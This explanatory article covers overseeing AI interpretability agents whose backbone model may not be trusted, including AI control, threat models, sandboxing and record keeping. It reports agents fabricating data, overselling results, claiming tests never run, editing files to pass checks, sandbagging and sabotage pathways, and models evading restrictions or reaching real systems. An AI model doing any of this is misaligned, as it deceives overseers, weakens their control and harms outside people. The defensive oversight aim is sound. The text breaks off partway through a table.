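# Overseeing AI interpretability agents whose underlying model is not trusted

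## What interpretability agents do and why their underlying model may not be trusted

An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments on a neural network and then explains, usually in ordinary English, what the network's parts do. The network under study is the target model, and the language model that drives the agent is the backbone. The backbone picks the experiments, writes the code for them, reads the results and drafts the report. Most backbones are general-purpose models of the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell as chatbots and coding assistants.

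Researchers want interpretability agents because modern networks have far more parts than people can study by hand. Some researchers also hope to use the results to judge whether a powerful AI system is safe. But the agent's underlying model is often a powerful AI system too, and its developer may be unable to show that it reports honestly. Overseeing an interpretability agent therefore largely means deciding which of its findings (the claims it reports about the target model) to believe.

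### Features and circuits

Developers train a neural network rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The training procedure they choose adjusts billions of connection strengths (the weights), and the resulting network can translate or write code without anyone knowing quite how. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Most interpretability agents work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the mechanisms inside a model.

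Its raw material is activations, the numbers that a network computes inside itself while it processes a particular input. One activation rarely means much alone, because each neuron (the network's basic unit) takes part in representing many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the activations that seem to stand for one concept each. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If h is the list of activations at one point in the network, then

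h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction in the dictionary, each z measures how strongly that feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. Training pushes almost all the z's to zero on any given piece of text, which is what makes the survivors readable.

In 2024 Anthropic used this kind of method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted millions of features. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and also on a picture of the bridge. This is only a correlation, so the researchers turned the feature up, which amounts to adding a multiple of its direction d to h, and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the bridge. This kind of experiment is a causal test, because it changes part of a network and measures the effect on the output.

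A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a very small one that a model trained on Python code uses to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the network, two neurons detect that a quotation mark has appeared and whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the network predicts the matching mark. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

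The example is unusually simple, partly because OpenAI had trained the model with nearly all its weights at zero so that people could understand how it works. Ordinary models are more complicated. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of those heads did this task only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally do it.

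Two kinds of causal test are very common in this work. Ablation switches a component off, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing the output with its average over other sentences. Wang and colleagues preferred the average, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the average. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. If patching in activations from a sentence with different names changes the model's answer, the component was carrying information about names.

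### From labels to agents

Until recently people did all of this by hand. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to automate the simplest part. GPT-4 read the passages on which a neuron was most active and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another model then predicted the neuron's activity on further text from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score was usually the correlation between predicted and true activity (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, course notes, 2024). OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. The explanations also covered only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

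There, GPT-4 mostly worked from examples that the researchers' pipeline had picked. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark from Sarah Schwettmann, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT, came with an "automated interpretability agent", a system that chose its own inputs. The benchmark consists of functions whose true behaviour its makers know. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes an agent studying an artificial neuron that responds to ground transportation. The agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car". When "car" scores highest, it tests planes and boats. Agents of this kind beat the existing methods but failed to accurately describe almost half of the benchmark's functions.

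The same group's MAIA (2024) applied the idea to real networks that process images. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a neuron responded to pictures of people in formal dress, and MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as the cause. It then edited a bow tie onto a picture of a face, and the neuron's response went up. MAIA also tended to wrongly confirm its first guess. Its tools are specific to interpretability, but the model that uses them can be replaced. MAIA used an off-the-shelf version of GPT-4 that could read images, and a later system built on its design, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

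By 2025, interpretability experiments no longer required a special-purpose system. In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan observed that someone can tell an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code to find a circuit in a model, and it will. Tan thought the bottleneck had moved from running the experiments to reviewing and trusting them. The agents of 2026 search for features as well as explain them, and they work through circuits component by component.

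### One investigation from start to finish

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that shows the usual loop clearly. In the run that the paper describes step by step, the underlying model is Claude Sonnet 4.6. The target model is a two-layer network that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE is not given this rule. It gets example inputs and outputs and a list of the components that matter, and has to work out what each component does. One of them is a block of neurons in the first layer.

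HyVE begins by observing the block, writing a plan and then code that records the block's output for different letters. The output for "x" is a distance of about 2.65 from the outputs for other letters, which are only 0.04 to 0.07 from each other. From this, HyVE hypothesizes that the block detects whether the current letter is "x" and passes on a yes-or-no signal.

HyVE tests the hypothesis with activation patching. It takes the block's output for a letter that is not "x" and inserts it where the letter is "x". If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as though the "x" were not there. It does, with an effect of about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The reverse swap gives about 0.99. HyVE then reports that the block is an indicator and describes what it detects. After examining the other component, it correctly describes the whole network as computing a running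 fraction.

If the test had not supported the hypothesis, HyVE would have recorded the failed idea and returned to the hypothesis step. It gets three rounds per component. If none succeeds, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so a reader of the final report needs to know which explanations passed a test and which were kept only because HyVE ran out of rounds.

The evidence is mixed on whether all this experimenting produces better explanations than a single pass. When Khan and colleagues removed either the observation step or the testing step, accuracy in describing the whole task fell for all four backbones they tried, by between 1 and 18 percentage points. But Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that an agent free to design its own experiments did about as well as the same model reading a fixed batch of results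 once.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent revise one-pass labels up to four times and ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised version ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the underlying model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. With four revisions and one original, a random pick would be a revision 80% of the time. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that revising helped the two stronger models, and it suggests that GPT-4o mini often made its labels worse.

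### A narrow task does not make a narrow model

HyVE's job looks small, with a few tools, a toy network and a form to fill in, but its underlying model is general-purpose. Schwettmann told Gordon that earlier methods for labelling neurons in image networks relied on models trained for that single task and able to do nothing else. In contrast, other customers use the same weights that run an interpretability agent to write software or discuss tax law. The agent's tools and instructions restrict what the model can do during the session, but they don't remove anything it learned in training.

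Haklay and colleagues found a harmless case of this. They built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already published explanations of, including the one for Mary and John. When they then asked the model directly about that circuit, with no experiments, it listed the individual attention heads and their roles from memory. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the investigation, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary.

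However, the agent also relied on its experimental results. When the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into those results, accuracy held up at moderate levels and dropped substantially once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. There is also no sign that the model concealed what it had memorised, since the reported setup tested circuit analysis and the model answered freely when asked. Still, Haklay and colleagues warn that such memorisation is easy to overlook without an explicit test. An overseer who judges the underlying model by the abilities it shows while working as an agent will underestimate it.

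### Why a finding may be wrong

Lack of skill is the most ordinary and best-documented cause of an agent's false findings. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to pick out the feature that best matched a given concept and found that the agents frequently misread their own measurements. Among HyVE's underlying models, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only about half of the code it ran worked. Mistakes like these can be serious, but the agent isn't placing them where a checker won't look. An agent that gets a certain share of findings wrong on networks with known answers will therefore probably get at least that share wrong on similar networks whose answers are unknown.

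Training can also teach a model to please whoever grades it. Developers train current models partly by grading their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well, and an answer can score well just by looking right. Tan and colleagues cite work on reward hacking, in which a system optimises a stand-in for the goal at the goal's expense. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, is a related problem. In interpretability, the risk is a report that looks like careful science but lacks the substance.

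Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code contained none. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of their circuits with the same information as HyVE but without its fixed steps. It ran a causal test in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 guessed the task from the examples without ever loading the network. Its descriptions of the overall task were exactly as accurate as HyVE's. A grader who looked only at those descriptions would have given both the same mark. (Behaviour like this does not reveal its own cause. An agent may skip a test because training rewarded shortcuts, or because it does not understand why the test matters.)

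The remaining possibility is deliberate deception, in which the model misreports to serve an aim that conflicts with its overseers' aims. The failures that Khan and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues describe look like ordinary error, and deception isn't needed to explain them. But Tan and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers trained models to deceive and found that the deception could survive later safety training. Barez and colleagues also warn that the standard safety measures, which work on a model's outward behaviour, are not robust to a model that only appears to share its developers' goals.

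A model might also have something to gain by deceiving the people who rely on its interpretability work. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment. An agent doing that work could be examining its own successor or another copy of itself.

A good track record does less to rule out deception than to rule out the other two causes. A model that misleads on purpose can report accurately on a thousand routine features and give a false report only on the finding that decides whether a system ships. A checker can therefore use test cases to measure the model's skill, but will learn rather little about its honesty from them.

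### Trusted and untrusted models

People who work on this problem call a model untrusted if it is capable enough that its developer cannot rule out that it would mislead on purpose. Such a model may well be perfectly honest. They call a model trusted if its developer is confident that it would not mislead on purpose, though a trusted model can still be wrong and often is.

The trusted model is usually the weaker one, because the easiest argument for trust is an argument from inability. To deceive its overseers throughout a long investigation, a model has to understand its situation, plan ahead, keep a false story consistent and behave well whenever someone might be testing it. If a model plainly cannot do these things, its developer can trust it without settling what, if anything, it is aiming at. That argument gets weaker with each gain in capability. For the strongest models a developer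 would need direct evidence about the model's aims, and there is no dependable way to get it. (Better interpretability is one of the hoped-for ways, which makes the position somewhat circular.)

AI control refers to safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its overseers. Much other safety work is meant to give a model good aims. Control researchers assume for the sake of argument that this has failed, and work out how much harm the model could do given what it can access, who reads its output and what happens when something looks wrong. Typically, an untrusted model does the work while a trusted model reads the record and passes the most suspicious parts to a person. These safeguards also catch many honest mistakes, so they are worth having even if deliberate deception is unlikely.

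The main reason not to build the agent on a trusted model is that the agent may do worse work if that model is less capable. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between their agents' scores and a general index of model capability, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. With HyVE, the small open model Qwen-3-Coder described a quarter of the tasks correctly, compared with 63% to 83% for the three frontier models. A single layer's dictionary in Tan and colleagues' benchmark also holds 131,072 features, far more than people will ever examine one by one, and if weak agents examine them instead, most of the labels may be worthless.

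The advantage varies. Claude Sonnet 5 came within half a point of the larger Claude Opus 5 on that benchmark, and Khan and colleagues found no underlying model that was best at everything. A developer could sensibly use a trusted model for routine labelling and an untrusted one only for questions the trusted model cannot answer.

Those are the questions on which the checker is weakest. The overseer of an untrusted agent has to use a less capable model and limited hours from human experts to judge work that was given to the stronger model because the weaker one could not do it. Khan and colleagues' results give some idea of the gap between models. Human raters scored how well each planned experiment would test its hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71 while Qwen-3-Coder's averaged 0.71. There is reason to doubt that a model that seldom designs sound tests can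 judge another model's tests well, although recognising a bad experiment may be easier than designing a good one.

Chenhao Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and many of the claims can be tested causally. This also makes the agents' work easier to check. Anyone who can run a script can repeat HyVE's swap and see whether the network stops responding to the "x". It is much harder to tell whether the agent chose the right experiment, or what it noticed but left out of the report. Checkers also can't compare the agent's explanation with a known correct one, because none exists for the parts of a real trained network.

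## Listing the ways an agent's research can go wrong

Nobody can check everything an interpretability agent does, so an overseer has to list the failures that would matter most. Security engineers call this list a threat model, and a team should write it before choosing safeguards. Otherwise the team is likely to guard against whatever its existing tools detect. For instance, a program that scans transcripts for forged data won't help against an agent that ran every experiment honestly but chose the wrong ones.

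The overseer starts with the decision that depends on the agent's finding, such as whether to release a model, publish a paper or set up an alarm, and asks what false report would change that decision for the worse. The overseer then goes back through each step of the investigation (the hypothesis, the data, the code, the reading of the results and the write-up) and lists the ways it could produce that report. Each entry should include a guess at the cause, how many errors it would take and who would notice.

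### Causes and patterns

An agent's failures can come from honest error, shortcuts or sabotage, which includes deliberately poor work and deception. Honest errors mostly occur where the work is hard. Shortcuts tend to occur where the agent is stuck or where it has learned in training that graders don't look. A competent saboteur would pick the places where the result matters.

A failure can also be concentrated, meaning that one or a few errors do the harm, or diffuse, meaning that the harm comes from many small errors that matter little individually. Any cause can produce either pattern. An agent that honestly misreads one feature in ten produces a diffuse failure, and so does one that skips causal tests that look tedious. The failure is concentrated if an agent ablates the wrong layer by mistake or invents the one measurement that a paper depends on.

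The cause and pattern of errors affect which checks can work. Random spot checks give a fair estimate of how often an agent makes honest errors. But if a saboteur plants one false label among a million, a random check of 1% of the labels will miss it 99 times out of 100. Diffuse sabotage is hard to detect because each piece of it looks like an ordinary mistake.

### What Goodfire saw in daily use

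Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes how agents behaved over several months of interpretability work at the company, which built its own agent, Scribe. Scribe could do useful research. Goodfire gave it a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder and the *E. coli* genome, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it found tracks ribosomal RNA, and human researchers had already reported that feature in a paper.

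However, Goodfire found its agents "biased toward optimism". When a bug or a failed download blocked an agent, it sometimes made up data and plotted the trend it expected the real data to show. Agents also presented weak results as strong ones. In one of Goodfire's examples, an F1 score of 0.5 was called "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. In another, a write-up was built around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Agents also mistook bugs for discoveries, accepting an accuracy of 100% at face value when an error in their own code had produced it.

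The mistaken discoveries look like honest errors. The invented data is a shortcut, and Goodfire describes this kind of behaviour as deliberate. Overselling weak results could be an honest error or deliberate. Human researchers do it too, and Goodfire uses their term for it, p-hacking. In Goodfire's example of invented data, the agent said openly that it would show the expected trend because it could not download the dataset. Anyone reading the transcript would catch this at once, but someone who saw only the finished figure might not.

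Goodfire thinks agents behave this way because research has nothing like the automatic tests that software engineers use. A coding agent can keep working until the tests pass, but a research agent has to judge for itself whether a result is too good to be true and when to accept that there is nothing to find. Goodfire thinks current models lack the experience for this. It expects many of these behaviours to disappear as models improve, and in the meantime it uses critic agents to review the work.

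Goodfire is describing its own experience and doesn't say how often the behaviours it reports occurred. The models it names, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, date from 2025, and there is some sign of progress since then. Anthropic describes its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. An overseer should put the behaviours Goodfire reports on the list, but will have to measure how common they are with the agent in use.

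### Overeagerness and sabotage

Researchers have found much less evidence of sabotage. Google DeepMind's Gram study put models through 17 simulated scenarios and found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3% of runs. The researchers interpreted many of these cases as overeagerness, meaning the model seemed to be trying too hard to finish its task rather than working against the people who set it.

Anthropic's monitoring of real use inside the company supports the same conclusion. When Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, hit a technical obstacle, it occasionally ignored instructions and common-sense norms to get past it. Anthropic found that it usually did so openly, and that it was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (single responses). Anthropic detected Mythos 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of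 completions, again to complete the user's task, and found no deliberate underperformance.

These percentages aren't comparable with Gram's because a single run can contain many completions, Gram's runs were simulations, and Anthropic can count only what its monitors caught.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran four Claude models, including Mythos Preview, as research agents inside a frontier AI company and gave them opportunities to undermine the work. They found no unprompted sabotage. This is reassuring about models that would sabotage research readily, but less so about a model that would do it only when confident it wasn't being tested.

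How to respond to a misbehaving agent depends partly on whether it is overeager or disloyal. An overeager agent has no reason to aim its errors at the most important result, and clearer instructions or firmer limits may be enough to stop it. But if an agent invented the ablation result behind a finding, anyone relying on that finding has no support for it, whatever the agent's motive.

### Anthropic's two pathways

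Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight "pathways" by which a model's actions could contribute to a catastrophe. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Most pathways involve actions such as planting security holes or copying the model to an outside server, but two concern AI safety research, which includes much interpretability work.

One is diffuse sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs below its ability. It writes buggy code, reports fake data, spends too long on experiments, explores unpromising ideas or gives false answers where people rely on its judgement. Each act is easy, but to do serious damage the model would have to do this very often while keeping its failure rate close to what people expect from its other work. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, also from February, gives an example in which small misreported results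 could add up until the company trusted a safeguard that it shouldn't, which the model could later exploit.

The other pathway is targeted sabotage, in which the model tampers with a few important experiments to reverse their results, or plants a damaging bug. It might also try to persuade staff that odd observations aren't worth investigating. This takes only a few acts, but they are difficult because the model has to recognise which experiments matter and where it is unlikely to be caught, and then tamper well.

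In April, Anthropic updated the analysis for Mythos Preview and rated how much each mitigating factor contributes to its confidence. For diffuse sandbagging, it rated the lack of any sign that the model is inclined to sandbag as moderate, after calling the same factor strong for Opus 4.6. It argues that rare underperformance could go unnoticed but would do little harm, while frequent underperformance would be obvious to researchers who watch the quality of the model's work.

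It also gave a moderate rating to human review, since nobody fully trusts the model's work and people therefore review it and validate important results. It gave monitoring a weak rating because a model may not need to write out any reasoning to do a slightly bad job. Training also got a weak rating, because Anthropic trains its models to do well on coding and machine-learning tasks that it can check, and thinks this probably carries over only somewhat to safety research.

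For targeted sabotage, monitoring got a moderate rating. Anthropic expects that it could reverse most of the harm if it discovered the sabotage reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of attempts would lead it to search for the rest. The lack of any sign that the model is inclined toward sabotage was again rated moderate, and ordinary error checking was rated weak.

Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to lead it to fundamentally wrong conclusions about a project, but it limits this claim to projects that are the main priority of at least one employee. An important circuit might meet that condition, but one feature label among hundreds of thousands will not. Anthropic also expects monitoring to work less well for "suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results", which are a large part of an interpretability agent's job.

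### The August report

Anthropic's stated level of risk has gone up. In February it was "very low but not negligible", and in April it was very low but higher than for previous models. In its newest report, from August 2026, which covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents but thought its arguments would probably still support "very low".

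*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outline of the same report, lays out the main argument about safeguards. A model that wanted to cause harm would probably have to try several times. Some of those attempts would probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then respond. This argument explicitly excludes diffuse sandbagging, which Anthropic addresses separately. Anthropic argues that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and is possible to catch, but concedes that it is hard to detect.

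Anthropic claims that current models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

The August threat model also excludes honest mistakes, whereas the February definition of sabotage included inadvertently altering the results of safety research. Mowshowitz objects that much of the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do. Someone overseeing an interpretability agent has to include mistakes among the ways its research can go wrong, even though leaving them out is defensible in a report about whether models might cause a catastrophe on purpose.

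No list will be complete. Anthropic said in April that it didn't believe anyone deeply understood the range of possible risks, but argued that the safeguards against its listed pathways would also cover most others. Mowshowitz finds the argument unconvincing, because having answers to eight problems you anticipated is weak evidence that you can handle one you didn't. He suggests, among other things, that monitors also flag anything they can't make sense of. An overseer can similarly read a few transcripts without looking for any particular failure.

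### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February *Sabotage Risk Report* with access to an unredacted version. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations that Anthropic used to look for bad aims. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. (A separate METR review found that the February *Risk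 Report* did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That part of the report deals with AI accelerating research, not sabotaging it.)

METR added that its confidence in its conclusion came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This record is reasonable evidence about dramatic kinds of sabotage but much weaker evidence about research quality, because a wrong feature label doesn't cause an incident. METR's criticisms also apply to the model's apparent lack of any inclination to sabotage, which Anthropic relies on in both research pathways. If the assessment misses minor misbehaviour, it could miss slightly poor work too.

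### Three jobs

The right list depends on the job. The table applies the same questions to three that an interpretability agent might do.

| Job | Single error that would matter | Errors that would have to accumulate | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a million features | A bug that attaches labels to the wrong features, or a wrong label on a feature that someone later uses as an alarm | Vague or wrong labels across one sensitive topic | Anyone who uses a label in an experiment; for most labels, nobody |
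| Explaining one circuit | A faulty or invented causal test behind the main claim | Slightly generous descriptions of many components | A researcher who repeats the test or tries the explanation on new inputs |
| Searching a model for a hidden goal before release | Dismissing the one real lead and reporting that nothing is wrong | Shallow searches and abandoned leads | Perhaps nobody until after release |

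If an agent labels a million features, an error rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong labels. That would be tolerable for many purposes, but it matters more which features are mislabeled. Suppose 200 of the features have to do with deception, and the agent gives half of them labels too vague to be useful. The overall error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, which no ordinary spot check would detect, but anyone who searches the labels for deception will miss half of those features. An overseer who anticipates this can sample sensitive topics much more heavily than the rest.

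Goodfire considers unreviewed experiments a fairly mild problem because they don't stop people from working on related questions. That seems right for a result that stays in a notebook. Unreviewed labels are a bigger problem because other people and programs will search them and build on them without knowing which ones anyone has checked.

A circuit explanation is the easiest of the three to oversee. It contains few claims, somebody probably cares about it, and a researcher can repeat the causal tests. The most damaging error would be in the test that supports the main claim, such as a patch applied at the wrong position in the text. Small errors can still add up. If an explanation covers ten components and each description has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A reader who checks two or three descriptions and finds no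 errors could easily become too confident in the whole explanation.

When an agent searches a model for a hidden goal, people will scrutinise a report that it found one, since that could delay the model's release. They have much less reason to question a report that it found nothing, but the agent would also write that report if it had given up early, misread the crucial measurement or decided to protect the model it was studying. Someone might discover the mistake after release, when the model does something harmful. By then it may be too late to reverse the decision, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

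An overseer needs evidence about the agent's search as well as its conclusion. That evidence includes which parts of the model the agent examined, which leads it dropped and why, and whether the same procedure finds a goal that somebody has planted.

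## Limiting the agent's access and recording its work

Before an interpretability agent starts work, its overseer has to decide what the agent can access and what the system will record. Limiting access reduces the harm that a careless or dishonest agent can do. The record determines which findings people can check later, because they can't recover a measurement that the system didn't save.

The usual rule in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. This is harder to apply to research than to payroll software, because nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions an investigation will require. Withholding any permission rules out some experiments, and the overseer should know which ones.

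### What the agent needs

The agent needs to read and replace the target model's activations. Otherwise it can't run causal tests, and can only compare the model's inputs with its outputs. A team can give the agent a copy of the weights, or keep the weights on a separate server and offer an interface that accepts requests such as "return this layer's output on this sentence" or "run the sentence again with this activation replaced". Those two operations would be enough for the swap that HyVE used to show that a block of neurons detects the letter "x".

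An agent that can work only through an interface can't use methods the interface's builders didn't anticipate, and usually can't edit the model's weights. For example, Goodfire's agent Scribe found an eigenvector that researchers could use to prune an image model's weights and reduce unwanted memorisation. An agent with access only to activations could not have tried the pruning.

There is little reason to withhold the weights of a model that anyone can download, such as GPT-2. There is more reason to withhold those of an unreleased frontier model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. An agent studying an unreleased frontier model should normally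 get only the interface, and a person can run the occasional experiment that needs more access.

The agent also needs somewhere to run code. Goodfire's biggest lesson from its own research was to give agents a notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes and keeps a session running between steps. With a notebook, the agent can load a large model once, run code in short pieces, and fix any piece that fails without reloading the model. An agent limited to ordinary scripts has to reload everything after even a trivial error, so it runs fewer experiments in the same time. Its work is also harder to review, since Goodfire's agents tended to leave many near-duplicate scripts with confusing names.

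A tight limit on computing time reduces how many variations an agent can try before one happens to look good, but it also discourages the repeat runs and controls that make a result believable. A sensible budget sets aside time for these checks.

The team should download the data before the run and confirm that the agent can open it. Goodfire's agents sometimes invented data when a download failed, so blocking access to data the agent needs can cause a false finding. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before a run, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a workaround. An agent that gets only the data the team thought to include may miss behaviour that appears in other data. It can partly make up for this by writing its own test sentences, as many circuit researchers do.

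### What it can do without

Without the internet, an agent can't search the literature, install new software or fetch a dataset it turns out to need partway through. The team can supply local copies of papers and common software packages, and a person can approve requests for anything else. The agent would still lose mostly speed and some unplanned discoveries, but this loss may be modest because the agent's underlying model already contains a great deal of knowledge. Goodfire notes that an agent studying a genomics model would recognise TAA, TAG and TGA as the DNA triplets that mark the end of a protein's instructions. The agent might need a database to identify a rarer pattern.

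Cutting off internet access also stops an agent from looking up the published explanation of a circuit and presenting it as its own discovery. But the agent can still recall the explanation from training, as the model that Haklay and colleagues tested did.

An agent shouldn't be able to change the code that scores its findings. Otherwise it could raise its score without improving its work, or introduce an error while trying to fix something. This restriction also prevents it from fixing bugs in the scoring code, but it can propose a change for a person to make.

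Instructing an agent not to edit files isn't always enough to prevent edits. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research. In early runs, it sometimes changed the files it was checking to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade edits. The researchers tightened the instructions, restricted its file access and added version control, which keeps every earlier version of a file so that changes are visible.

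It is harder to decide whether agents should have access to each other's workspaces. Agents that share notes can build on each other's partial results and avoid duplicating work. But Goodfire treats agreement among several agents as a form of replication, which only makes sense if they didn't copy the conclusion from one another. A reasonable compromise is to open the workspaces after every agent has filed its report. Even then, agents with the same underlying model may agree because they share a misconception.

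### Covering every route by which code can run

Many coding agents come with permission settings for individual tools, such as the command line or the file editor. These settings are useful, but Goodfire found that in several common coding agents they did not cover code run through a notebook.

The limits should therefore apply to the whole environment in which the code runs, usually called a sandbox. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, no notebook, script, scheduled job or helper agent inside it can get online, whichever tool started it. Limits on file access should also cover the whole sandbox, so the scoring code is safest on a machine that the sandbox can't reach, or on a disk that the operating system makes read-only for the sandbox.

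InfoQ (2026) describes how Anthropic applied this idea in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. Code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. The original design shared only a selected folder with the virtual machine and kept passwords and keys outside it. A list of approved websites was not enough by itself, because an approved service can still pass data to the wrong account.

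A sandbox can also fail because somebody set it up wrongly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running in an outside company's environment, where a configuration error had left the internet available. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself.

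It now recommends that such tests run without internet access by default, connected only to the model being tested, and that the configuration be checked before every evaluation. It also recommends phrasing the model's limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents the claim was false, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

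These recommendations are for cybersecurity tests, but most of them take an interpretability team very little work. Before each run, a short program inside the sandbox can try to open an outside website, read the held-out data and overwrite the scoring code. The run should start only if all three attempts fail.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts more cases into four categories. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and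 the behaviour significantly less serious than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later.

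Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can be sure of controlling its agents.

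The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped enabling internet access as standard when it tests models' hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on while testing Claude Mythos 5, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

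None of these were interpretability agents, and cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward a model for getting past obstacles. The police tip is harder to dismiss for that reason, since that task had nothing to do with hacking. Goodfire also saw similar persistence when its agents met a failed download. Giving up live web access is an easier decision for an interpretability team than it was for Anthropic, because the agent's target model and most of its data can sit inside the sandbox. Anthropic gave up tests on the live web that it needs to learn how its models browse.

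### The record that later checks need

Bai and colleagues ask for a standard package of a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a final report. For an agent, they also collect the human prompts and intermediate logs. The record should also include failed runs, even those the agent considers irrelevant.

| Part of the record | What it lets a checker find out |
|---|---|
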